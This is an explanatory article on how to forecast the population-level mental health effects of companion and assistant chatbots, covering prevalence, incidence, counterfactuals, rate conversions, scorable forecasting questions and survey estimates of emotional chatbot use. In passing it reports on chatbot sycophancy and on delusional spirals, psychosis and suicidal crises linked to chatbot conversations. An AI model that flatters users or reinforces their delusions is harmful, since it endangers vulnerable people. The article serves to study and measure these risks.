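# Forecasting the Population-Level Mental Health Effects of Companion and Assistant Chatbots

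## What a population forecast of chatbot effects involves

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a billion people have started using chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. Most people use chatbots for help with tasks, but some also talk about their marriages, panic attacks or loneliness, and some treat one as a friend or partner. A population forecast estimates how much chatbot use will raise or lower the amount of illness and distress in a country, or the world, over a stated period. The total illness and distress in that period is the *population burden*. The *attributable burden* is the difference between that total and what it would have been had people not used chatbots, and it is negative if chatbots help on balance.

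The main difficulty is that a small effect on very many people and a severe effect on very few can both matter. If chatbots made all 100 million adult users in a hypothetical country slightly more distressed, by a twentieth of a standard deviation on a questionnaire, no user would notice and no doctor could detect it in a patient. But if 10% of them had previously scored above the threshold for probable depression, and scores follow a bell curve, about 10.9% would now do so, which is some 900,000 more people. If average distress instead stayed the same, but one user in 100,000 had a psychotic episode each year that would not otherwise have happened, that would be 1,000 people a year, some of whom would lose a job, a marriage or their lives.

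A single study cannot detect both the small shift in the average and the extra psychotic episodes. A randomised trial of about 12,500 people, half of them given a chatbot, would have a good chance of detecting the shift, but researchers would have to run it sixteen times, for a year each, to expect one extra psychotic episode. Hospital records are better suited to counting the episodes, but they would miss the shift, because a change of a twentieth of a standard deviation doesn't send people to hospital. A forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate of each effect, based on different evidence. Both effects may also be present at once. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on feedback loops between chatbots and their users' beliefs, predicts the greatest risk among people already vulnerable to mental illness and subtler effects across the population. The two effects could also go in opposite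 directions, if chatbots comfort most lonely users a little but badly harm a few.

### Why assistants belong in the forecast

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed or mainly used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Assistant chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose, and people use them mostly for tasks and sometimes for personal matters. Forecasting the effects of companions alone would be natural, since they are meant for emotional attachment.

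Chatbots have so many users that even a small share of personal messages adds up to a large number. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, though one person with two accounts may count twice, as Radar Digital notes in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages from adults with accounts. Users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 1.9% would be roughly 340 million a week. Work-related requests also fell from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, as Rijo (2026) found in OpenAI's data in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since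 July 2024*.

People also slide from one kind of use into the other, which the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei calls "relational drift". Someone who already asks a chatbot about everything else ends up asking it about their life. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports Wei's idea alongside figures from the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusions linked to chatbots. Its founder says that only about 5% of these conversations began with a person seeking therapy. Most of the cases involve ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence that it is riskier than other chatbots, because people choose whether to submit their stories and the most widely used chatbot would supply the most cases even if it were no riskier than the rest.

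Another reason, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), is that the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whatever the product is called. Surveys often don't distinguish between companion and assistant chatbots either. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and its examples included ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI.

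A person who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets is not comparable to a person who says goodnight to a Replika partner. But some assistant users do talk to the chatbot about personal matters. Suppose companions have 50 million regular users and assistants have a billion. If one assistant user in twenty talks about personal matters, that group is as large as the companion group. A forecast that left out assistant users would then miss half of the relevant people, but the error would be much larger if it treated all billion as Replika users.

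### The basic measures

Epidemiologists use a few measures for these forecasts, and an imaginary city of 100,000 adults can illustrate most of them. In January, 8,000 of the adults have depression, a *prevalence* of 8%. Over the following year, 2,760 of the other 92,000 become depressed, an *incidence* of 3% a year. Prevalence depends on how long an illness lasts as well as how often it starts, so a chatbot that helped people recover faster would lower the prevalence of depression but might not change its incidence.

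The *base rate* is how common an outcome is before chatbots have any effect. If 3% of well adults in the city become depressed each year before anyone there has used a chatbot, a typical group of 10,000 well adults should have 300 new cases a year. If 10,000 well adults then start talking with a chatbot every night, 360 of them might become depressed within the year. The chatbot caused the extra 60 cases only if the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to these same people without the chatbot, is 300 cases. It could be higher, because people who take to talking with a chatbot every night may well have been lonelier than their neighbours to begin with. If 340 of them would have become depressed anyway, the chatbot added 20 cases.

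Researchers can't observe a counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, most reliably by randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not. Without random assignment, they face the problem of *reverse causation*, where distress leads to chatbot use and the two are correlated even if the use does no harm. Distress and chatbot use may also cause each other. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a paper on how delusions might develop in users, describes it as plausible that existing symptoms drive unhealthy use, which then makes the symptoms worse.

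Suppose the counterfactual is 300 cases. The *relative risk* is 3.6% divided by 3.0%, or 1.2. The *odds ratio* compares odds, the number of people who fall ill divided by the number who do not. Here it is 360/9,640 divided by 300/9,700, or 1.21. The *number needed to harm* is how many people must be exposed for one more to have the bad outcome, here 10,000 divided by 60, or about 167. All three numbers describe the same 60 additional cases, although "20% more depression" sounds much worse than "one extra case in 167 users".

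The odds ratio and the relative risk are nearly equal here because few people in the example fall ill. They differ more when the outcome is common. If a risk rises from 40% to 50%, the relative risk is 1.25 and the odds ratio is 1.5. Press reports seldom explain this. For instance, News4JAX's *How AI could be adding to the growing issue of mental illness* (2026) reported that the odds of moderate depression were 30% higher among people who used AI at least daily. If 30% of everyone else had moderate depression, 35.8% of daily users would have it, whereas a reader might expect 39%. The Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study, which Roy Perlis of Harvard Medical School led, presents the result as an association. The study does not estimate how many daily users would have had moderate depression if they had not used AI daily, so the figure cannot go into a forecast as an effect.

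Many studies measure scores on a scale instead of diagnoses, and report an *effect size in SD*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and chatbot users average one point more than a comparison group, the effect size is 0.1 SD. The small shift in the invented country of 100 million was 0.05 SD. Converting that shift into 900,000 people also required knowing where the cut-off was and what share of people were already above it.

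### From a population to a burden

A forecast estimates a series of quantities, each used to estimate the next: the population, the share exposed, the dose, the effect per exposed person, how long that effect lasts, and finally the burden attributable to chatbots.

Take, as an example, a forecast for 50 million adults over one year. The share exposed is the share who use a chatbot in the relevant way, and it depends heavily on how "relevant" is defined. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a study in which McBain and colleagues ran a single classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21% of the conversations qualified when they required an identifiable person seeking help for a psychological problem, but 4.90% qualified, 23 times as many, when any mental health content was enough. The forecast therefore has to define exposure the same way as the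 study that supplies the effect, because an effect measured in people who seek help for a psychological problem does not carry over to everyone who has mentioned a bad mood.

If 10% of 50 million adults use a chatbot, 5 million are exposed. Their *dose* is how much, how long or how intensely they use it. In this example, 1 million talk to it daily and 4 million occasionally. The forecast also depends on the effect per exposed person, which can differ in size or even direction between doses. If daily use causes one extra episode of depression a year for every 200 people, and occasional use prevents one for every 1,000, the result is 5,000 extra episodes and 4,000 prevented, a net increase of 1,000 a year.

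*Persistence* is how long the effect lasts, including after a person stops using the chatbot. If an episode lasts six months on average, 1,000 attributable episodes amount to a burden of 500 person-years of depression. Persistence is hard to measure in short studies, since a four-week trial cannot show what happens in the eleventh month. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how to assess chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who seem to drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, and a test of single replies would miss that drift.

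The invented total is sensitive to the assumed rate of harm. If daily use had caused one extra episode for every 250 people instead of every 200, harm and benefit would have cancelled out. At one in 300, chatbots would have had a net benefit. With a base rate of 3% a year, distinguishing one in 200 from one in 300 would require a trial of hundreds of thousands of people. When harms and benefits are of similar size, a forecaster may know each fairly well and still not know whether the net effect is good or bad.

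### Messages, weeks and people

Much of the data on distress among chatbot users comes from automatic systems that flag worrying messages, and the results appear as rates. No fixed factor converts between a rate per message, a rate per weekly user and a rate per person per year.

Imagine a chatbot with 10,000 users, all of whom use it every week of the year and send 50 messages a week. Ten of them are in constant distress, and each sends 40 flagged messages every week. Another 520 people have one bad week each at some point in the year. These bad weeks are spread evenly, so ten people have one in any given week, and each of the ten sends five flagged messages. The three rates come out like this:

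| Rate | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per message | 450 of 500,000 messages in a week | 0.09% |
| Per weekly user | 20 of 10,000 users in a week | 0.2% |
| Per person per year | 530 of 10,000 people in a year | 5.3% |

Of the 530 people with a flagged message in the year, the ten in constant distress make up under 2% but send 89% of the flagged messages. If those ten left, the share of messages flagged would drop from 0.09% to 0.01%. A company could report that as a great improvement, even though the number of people with a flagged message would fall only to 520.

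Multiplying the weekly rate by 52 gives 10.4%, about twice the true figure, because it counts the ten people who are in distress all year 52 times each. Using the weekly rate as the yearly rate gives 0.2%, which is far too low. A steady weekly rate of 0.2% is consistent with any yearly rate from 0.2% to 10.4%. The yearly rate would be 0.2% if the same twenty people were in distress every week, and 10.4% if twenty new people were in distress each week. Finding the actual yearly rate requires following the same people over time.

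A topic can come up for a much larger share of users than of conversations. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* examined a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of American volunteers. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8% of the conversations, but 47% of the people had at least one such conversation. A gap can appear even within a single week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that possible signs of heightened emotional attachment appeared in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. Heavy users can also account for most of the messages in a set of logs. Mills Rodrigo describes research on delusions that drew on nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, or about 20,000 each. The average ChatGPT user in mid-2025 sent about 26 messages a week. Even if half of each person's 20,000 messages were the chatbot's replies,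 the average user would have needed more than seven years to write the other half.

None of the three rates in the table is an incidence. Some of the 530 people were ill before they first used the chatbot, and a flagged message is a possible sign of distress, not a diagnosis. The rates also don't measure how much the chatbot contributed.

### Why there is no official estimate

No official estimate of the attributable burden exists yet. In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, the psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon writes that there is also no reliable estimate of how often harms occur or whether they are becoming more common. Hudon's team studied 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises. Suicide made up more than half of the cases with a clearly described severity, but that share reflects what newspapers print. Only one case came with clinical or police records.

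Direct collections of cases have a similar limit. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from users, relatives and others, and 44.9% involved a suspected first episode of mental illness. That percentage covers only reported cases, and nobody knows how many users they came from, so it can't be used to calculate incidence. Medicine built systems for tracking drug side effects after the thalidomide disaster, and Hudon thinks chatbots may follow a similar path, but for now they lack such monitoring.

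The companies hold most of the logs that could fill the gap, and Mills Rodrigo blames their secrecy for much of the public's ignorance. Access to the logs would help researchers estimate exposure and dose. It would help less in estimating the counterfactual, because the logs don't cover people who never signed up or show how users would have fared without the chatbot. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services found little scientific evidence so far for causal links that hold across a population, so a health agency that published an estimate of the mental health burden today would have to assume the causal effect.

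## Choosing the outcome and writing a question that can be scored

With no official estimate available, a forecaster has to decide exactly what to forecast. "Mental health" includes both feelings that a fifth of adults report and illnesses that begin in a few people per ten thousand each year. The table lists the main candidate outcomes, the measures researchers commonly use, and roughly how soon an effect could appear.

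| Outcome | Common measure | How soon an effect could show |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale: 20 questions, total 20–80 | Days to weeks |
| Depressive symptoms | PHQ-9: nine questions on the past two weeks, total 0–27 | Weeks |
| Anxiety symptoms | GAD-7: seven questions on the past two weeks, total 0–21 | Weeks |
| Life satisfaction and wellbeing | A 0–10 rating of one's life, or the WHO-5: five questions on the past two weeks, rescaled to 0–100 | Weeks to months |
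| Emotional dependence | Questionnaires adapted from research on smartphone or internet addiction | Months |
| Psychosis | Diagnoses in clinical records | Weeks in one person, a year or more in national records |
| Self-harm and suicide | Surveys, emergency visits and death registration | Days in emergency data, about a year or more in final death counts |

On both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, clinicians usually take a score of 10 or more to mean at least moderate symptoms.

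### How common the outcomes are

Estimates of loneliness depend on how the question is worded. Bruce, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Loneliness in the United States*, gave the full UCLA loneliness scale to 20,096 Americans, but government surveys often have room for only one question. The CDC's *Lack of Social Connection* uses "How often do you feel lonely?", with five answers from "always" to "never". In KFF's *Loneliness and Social Support Networks*, based on a 2023 survey, 15% of adults and 31% of those under 30 said they had always or often felt lonely in the past year. Gallup found that about one in five adults had felt lonely for "a lot of the day yesterday". The KFF and Gallup results are compatible because people who are not often lonely still have lonely days.

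The gap between estimates is wider for depression than for anxiety. *Symptoms of Anxiety and Depression Among Adults* used the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts and found that 21.4% of US adults had depressive symptoms, including mild ones, in 2022. Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo (2026), in *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, reported that 4.5% of adults regularly had feelings of depression in 2025. The corresponding figures for anxiety were 18.2% and 12.5%.

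Life satisfaction and wellbeing are measured as averages rather than prevalence. They are worth including because someone with no symptoms already scores zero on the PHQ-9, so a chatbot that made them happier wouldn't change their depression score.

Emotional dependence on chatbots involves a chatbot by definition, so its base rate was zero before chatbots existed. The uncertainty is about how many people are dependent and whether the dependence harms them.

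Psychotic disorders are rare, with a few dozen new cases per 100,000 people a year. A question about them should require a diagnosis, because strange beliefs alone don't establish a disorder. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* points out that people can believe in demon attacks and still function well if everyone around them shares the belief. Hospital records can't supply a count of "AI psychosis" because it is not a diagnosis.

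Suicide is rarer still in any one year, at 13.7 deaths per 100,000 Americans in 2024 according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*. If chatbots raised that rate by 1%, they would cause almost 500 more deaths a year, which is smaller than the drop of about 650 in the annual total between 2022 and 2024. Attempts are much more common. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, estimated that 2.3 million adults and 738,000 teenagers attempted suicide in 2025. For the first time, it also asked teenagers about self-harm without suicidal intent, and 11.2% reported it. Another 5.6% declined to answer, so a change in willingness to answer could look like a change in self-harm.

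Emergency departments provide the fastest data, usually within a day of a visit, but the share of visits for suspected suicide attempts can rise just because total visits fall. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, found that the rate rose from 73.3 to 78.9 per 10,000 visits by 12- to 17-year-olds between 2024 and 2025. The rate rose by nearly 8%, but the number of suspected attempts rose by only about 2%. Most of the increase in the rate came from teenagers making fewer emergency visits overall.

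### What the research on harms can supply

The research literature does not yet give forecasters clear rates of mental health harm from chatbots, or show clearly how badly these harms affect users. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) identified 3,137 articles and included 119. Its list of 22 types of risk and harm comes from 32 conceptual papers, which discuss possible harms without collecting new data.

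Many items on the list are not mental health outcomes. The most frequently mentioned were data security and privacy (13 papers), false statements by chatbots (12) and bias (12). Each might lead to distress, but a forecaster would still have to estimate how often it does. Many of the empirical studies didn't measure outcomes in users either. Of 29 papers on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested how chatbots respond to invented messages. Such a test can reveal bad advice, but not whether a real user would follow it. Six of the seven papers on AI psychosis were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots on simulated conversations.

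Dependence had the most papers, 36, but 19 of them correlated dependence with distress at a single point in time, so they can't show which came first. One study followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. Researchers have not checked the dependence questionnaires against clinical assessments, and some questionnaires mix emotional attachment with relying on a chatbot for work. On one questionnaire, 76% of 1,000 users scored as lightly to moderately dependent, whereas OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of weekly users. The two figures describe different people and use different definitions, but a forecast of "dependence" could be wrong by a factor of 500 if the forecaster used one definition and the judge used the other.

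Diel and colleagues excluded papers on benefits, and they warn readers not to conclude from the review that chatbots are mostly harmful. They included preprints and did not assess study quality. The review is useful for deciding which harms to look for, but not for estimating their rates or the net effect of chatbots.

### What a statistic will read and what chatbots caused

The question "What will the rate of teenage depression be in 2028?" resolves directly when the agency that runs the survey publishes a number. No survey can answer "How much of it will chatbots have caused?", because that depends on what the rate would have been without chatbots.

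The question of whether depression rates will rise can have a different answer from the question of whether chatbots raise them. The share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024, according to SAMHSA (2025), and then to 15.1% in 2025. ChatGPT came out during that period. Anyone who bet in 2022 that chatbots would push the national rate up would have lost, but might still have been right that chatbots do harm. If chatbots had added half a percentage point by 2025, the rate without them would have been 14.6%. The fall isn't evidence that chatbots helped, either. Singichetti and colleagues discuss a similar fall in teenagers' emergency visits since 2021, and give the end of pandemic disruption and suicide prevention campaigns as possible reasons.

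National surveys can also miss a large effect. An estimated 4.5% of adults regularly felt depressed in 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2% to 4.8%. With that much sampling error in each year, the rate would have to change between two years by about 0.4 percentage points, or about 1.1 million adults, for the change to be statistically significant. Chatbots could raise or lower the number of regularly depressed adults by several hundred thousand without clearly moving this statistic.

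A forecaster can resolve the causal question by tying it to the result of a future trial, such as a *deactivation experiment*, in which researchers randomly assign existing users either to stop using a technology for a time or to keep using it. A larger trial is less likely to get the direction of the effect wrong. If chatbots worsen depression scores by 0.05 SD, a trial of 1,000 people would have about a one in five chance of showing an improvement instead, compared with about one in 400 for a trial of 12,500.

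A natural experiment could also resolve the question. If one state banned companion chatbots for minors, researchers could compare the change in teenage depression there with the change in similar states. The question would have to name the comparison states in advance, because a judge who chose them later could choose states that produce a particular answer. Either kind of study resolves the question only for the people, chatbots and period it covers. For example, a study in which people stop using a chatbot for eight weeks may not reveal the effects of using one for five years.

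### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim that chatbots will cause a mental health crisis is hard to prove wrong. The version in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, that their growing use "may trigger a new public health crisis", is harder still, because "may" is compatible with anything that happens. A forecaster could replace the claim with two questions:

1. Will SAMHSA's first published figure from its 2028 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, released by 31 December 2029, show that at least 18.0% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year?
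2. Take the first preregistered trial, published by 31 December 2030, that randomly assigns at least 12,500 US adults who discuss personal matters with a chatbot every week either to stop for at least eight weeks or to carry on. Will average PHQ-9 scores at the end be at least 0.05 SD higher among those assigned to carry on?

The first question's threshold is about 700,000 teenagers above the 2025 level but below the 2021 rate of 20.8%. Someone who thinks a crisis means a return to that rate could use it instead, as long as they choose the threshold before seeing the data. A "yes" would mean teenage depression had risen a lot, whatever the reason.

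The second question is about cause. "Preregistered" means that the researchers published their plan beforehand, and "first" prevents anyone from picking a favourite from several trials. The question needs a matching one on whether scores will be at least 0.05 SD *lower* among those who carry on, so that a benefit can count as well as a harm. Both should be void if nobody runs such a trial, which is quite likely given how large it must be. A smaller minimum size would make an answer more likely but less reliable.

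### How questions go wrong

A forecast is easy to defend if people can choose the outcome afterwards. A critic of chatbots could cite Mental Health America's *Youth reporting frequent thoughts of suicide reached record high in 2025*, while a defender could cite SAMHSA's finding that fewer teenagers had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025 than in 2021. Mental Health America's figure comes from online tests that people chose to take, so it may reflect a change in who visits the website, whereas SAMHSA surveys a national sample.

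National surveys can seem to disagree about depression trends. Becker's Behavioral Health's *US depression rate remains near record high* reports Gallup's finding that depression among adults under 30 rose from 13% in 2017 to 28% in 2026, whereas SAMHSA found a decline among 18- to 25-year-olds between 2021 and 2025. The surveys define depression differently and the comparisons start in different years, so a forecaster has to specify the definition and the starting year in advance. Testing many outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. If chatbots had no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, a researcher who tested all ten at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "effect".

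Revisions to the data can reverse the answer to a forecasting question. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,789 suicides in 2025, just 35 fewer than in 2024. The 2025 figure is provisional and may change, as some deaths take a long time to investigate. "Will there be fewer suicides in 2025 than in 2024?" could resolve yes on the provisional count and no on the final one. Good Judgment Open's question about whooping cough, *How many cumulative year-to-date US resident cases of pertussis* (2026), avoids this problem by specifying the data "as first reported by the CDC" for a particular week.

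A precise question can still count only harms. "How many people will become depressed because of chatbots?" leaves out everyone whose depression a chatbot prevented. "Will a published study find that chatbots worsen depression?" is worse, because with enough studies, at least one will probably find harm by chance even if the average effect is zero.

### Existing forecasts

A brief search of Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where the public makes forecasts, found no question about how much chatbots will change any of these outcomes. The closest questions are about national statistics or future AI capabilities. The search may have missed relevant questions, and there may be others on platforms such as Kalshi and Polymarket.

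Manifold's *Which states in the USA will have a higher suicide rate* links to a question on whether the national suicide rate would be lower in 2024 than in 2022. Forecasters gave it a 32% chance in December 2024, and the rate was lower. One common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. This forecast scored (0.32 − 1)², or about 0.46, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill, since events with a 32% chance happen about a third of the time, and it takes many resolved questions to distinguish skill from luck.

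On the benefit side, *Will an AI system show emergent capabilities in psychotherapy before 2028?* stood at 65% on Manifold in November 2025. It resolves yes if an AI system shows a "psychotherapy result better than 95% of human psychotherapist in practice or in clinical study". The wording doesn't specify whether "result" means patients' recovery, their satisfaction or a test score, and commenters were already arguing over a study based on a written test. In October 2024, 44 Metaculus forecasters put the chance that clinical psychologists will be expected to use AI tools in diagnosis by the end of 2028 at 27% (*By December 31st, 2028, will it be considered best practice*, 2023). However, wide use of AI in diagnosis wouldn't show whether patients were better off.

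Other questions have had problems with how their terms were defined. Metaculus resolved *What will be the largest customer base* (MaxR, 2021), a question about romantic AI companions, as "Ambiguous" after 83 people had forecast on it. *What will be the established name for AI-fueled psychosis/acute mental illness/delusional behavior?*, on Manifold, came with a warning from its creator that traders should expect a "vibes-y resolution".

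The National Health Interview Survey will soon offer a better opportunity. It added a loneliness question in 2024, according to IPUMS, a survey data archive. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Upcoming Releases* (2025), which is updated weekly, lists the report on the 2025 answers for 9 December 2026. Forecasters could predict the percentage of respondents who report loneliness and score themselves once the report is out, though two years of data would be too few to show much about chatbots.

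## Counting the people exposed and projecting growth

After choosing an outcome, a forecaster needs to know how many people use chatbots in a way that could affect it. The total number of chatbot users is fairly easy to find, but estimates of how many use one for comfort, company or advice about their feelings differ more than twentyfold, largely because researchers have counted different things.

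### How many people use chatbots at all

The Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. About one in four of those users, or roughly 12% of all adults, use them daily, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Teenagers use chatbots more. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew finding that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried a chatbot and 28% used one daily.

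OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users gives a rough sense of how many people use chatbots worldwide, but adding other chatbots' users to it would count many people more than once. In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University polled about 4,000 American adults and classed 27% of them as "companion users". Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary on the poll, reports that 83% of these users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, 64% Gemini, 34% Copilot and 33% Meta AI. These shares add up to 214%, so companion users had used an average of just over two of the four.

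Totals for companion chatbots are harder to interpret. Replika's maker claims more than 40 million users, whereas Knox (2025) says only that Replika, Character.AI and the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce each have millions of active users. *L'IA émotionnelle, un ami qui vous veut du bien ?* (Hoibian, 2026) cites over 10 million downloads for Replika and over 50 million for Character.AI, but downloads include people who deleted the app the same day. Surveys suggest that companions account for a small part of the emotional use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) found that a third of British adults had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% used a general-purpose assistant and 5% a purpose-built companion, so fewer than 2% of all the adults surveyed would have used a companion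 for this purpose.

### Why estimates run from 3% to 70%

*Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviews surveys from January 2024 to April 2026. It cites reports that anywhere from 3% to 70% of AI users use it for their mental health.

The 3% comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic classified 131,484 of 4.5 million conversations with Claude as "affective", or 2.9%, so the figure is a share of conversations rather than users. For the 70%, Bodner and colleagues cite Common Sense Media, which surveyed 1,060 American teenagers about AI companions in spring 2025. From the same survey, Knox cites the 52% of teenagers who use AI companions at least a few times a month, while Bodner and colleagues use 12% in their own calculations, the share who used AI for emotional or mental health support. The 70%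 isn't really the maximum either, since their table includes a web survey of 506 people in India in which 88% of students said they turned to AI during times of stress.

Definitions of a companion user can be very broad. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie, 2026) lists the seven uses that qualified someone in the Elon poll. They include romantic chat and company when lonely, but also amusement, so a person who asks ChatGPT for limericks may count.

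The denominator also matters. Elon's 27% is a share of all adults, and since about half of American adults use chatbots, it would be around 55% of chatbot users. Denominators can also change when one paper cites another. Rousmaniere and colleagues surveyed 499 American adults with a mental health condition. Bodner and colleagues report the survey's 49% result as a share of those who used language models, but *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports it as a share of all participants.

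More people count as users when the time window is longer. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. If an AI relationship means daily use, the yearly figure overstates the number of people who have one by a factor of about eight.

The way a survey frames its question can also change the estimate. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, asked English students which kinds of mental health support they had accessed in the past year, and listed AI beside websites and specialist services. 2.7% chose AI. In overlapping months, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, asked young Americans whether they had ever sought advice or help from AI when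 feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1% had. The countries and time windows differ, but Okechukwu and colleagues think their framing may have lowered their estimate. A teenager who had complained to ChatGPT about a row with a friend might say yes to the American question but not think of the conversation as accessing support.

Estimates also depend on who answers the survey. *Exploring Real-World Use* found that 40% of the first-year applied psychology students it recruited had some experience of using chatbots for mental health support, compared with 5% of 428 American students in early 2024. Even two surveys that each covered about 1,800 American adults produced 24% and 35%. Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI bots may write 30–50% of the responses to unverified online surveys. In their review, the five polls that verified respondents' identities averaged 19%, and the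 other fourteen averaged 35.8%. Bots may explain part of that gap, but the two groups of polls also covered different populations and asked different questions.

### How much weight the 27% can bear

Bodner and colleagues' estimate, 27% of AI users, is a weighted average of the surveys. The unweighted average is 30%. Averaging can reduce random error, but it can't correct for the fact that several of the surveys measured different things.

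The three largest surveys, by SurveyMonkey, Norton and Kantar, supply about two-thirds of the respondents, so any average weighted by sample size mostly reflects them. The calculation used 23% for SurveyMonkey's 25,030 American adults, but that was the result for millennials, and the result for baby boomers was 8%. Norton's 36% was the share of parents who said their child used AI for emotional support or companionship. When a survey let people describe their uses in their own words, Bodner and colleagues took the largest figure related to mental health. Some results, including the 13.1%, are shares of everyone surveyed rather than of AI users, which instead lowers the average.

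Of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, 27% would be 324 million people, and 19%, the figure from identity-verified polls, would be 228 million. Either estimate could be far off, and both include people who tried it once. Bodner and colleagues say an exact estimate is impossible. A national forecast is safer starting from one well-designed survey of that country, with a known question and denominator, than from the average.

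### Shares of messages

Chatterji and colleagues' figure of 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection can look like evidence against all of these surveys, but it is a share of ChatGPT messages, not of people. (Bodner and colleagues cite it as a share of conversations, which is different again.)

At about 26 messages a week, of which about 1.9% were personal, the average ChatGPT user in mid-2025 would have sent one personal message every two weeks. If 27% of users sent all the personal messages, they would average just under two a week each, and if only 5% did, about ten. The message share is compatible with either scenario and many others, so it is more useful as a check on the total number of personal messages. Whatever number of people a forecaster chooses, their personal messages have to add up to about 1.9% of all messages, so a forecast in which 27% of users spend an hour every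 night on personal conversations cannot be right for ChatGPT in 2025.

### The surveys side by side

Two more surveys cover adults. Dorit Hadar Shoval surveyed 584 AI users in Israel and found that 29.3% used AI for mental health support, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that the study counted emotional support, coping advice and other help with mental health. In France, the research centre CRÉDOC asked about AI as "psychological support", a friend or a lover.

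| Survey | What counted as use | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, early 2025, by McBain and colleagues | Advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21, February–March 2025 | 13.1% ever |
| RAND, late 2025, by McBain and colleagues | Mental health advice from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | 19.2% ever |
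| Okechukwu and colleagues | AI as one of several kinds of mental health support | 24,132 students in England, mostly aged 11–18, February–May 2025 | 2.7% in the past year |
| Hadar Shoval, as reported by Blizovsky | Emotional support or help with coping | 584 AI users in Israel, reported November–December 2026 | 29.3% ever |
| Kirk and colleagues | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | 2,028 UK adults, published 2025 | 33% in the past year, 8% weekly, 4% daily |
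| CRÉDOC, as reported by Hoibian | AI as psychological support, friend or lover | 3,000 people in France aged 15 and over, January 2026 | 23% of under-40s |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Any of seven uses, from amusement to romantic chat | About 4,000 US adults, May 2026 | 27% |

Young adults may use chatbots this way more than teenagers do. Allem and colleagues, in *JAMA Network Open*, surveyed 1,500 people aged 18 to 24 and found that 34% had used AI for mental health at some point and 27% had in the past month. RAND's November figure for ever-use among people aged 18 to 21 was 24.1%, lower than even Allem and colleagues' past-month figure. The French survey found slightly more use among people aged 25 to 39 (25%) than among those aged 15 to 24 (22%), so a forecaster shouldn't assume that use falls steadily after the teenage years.

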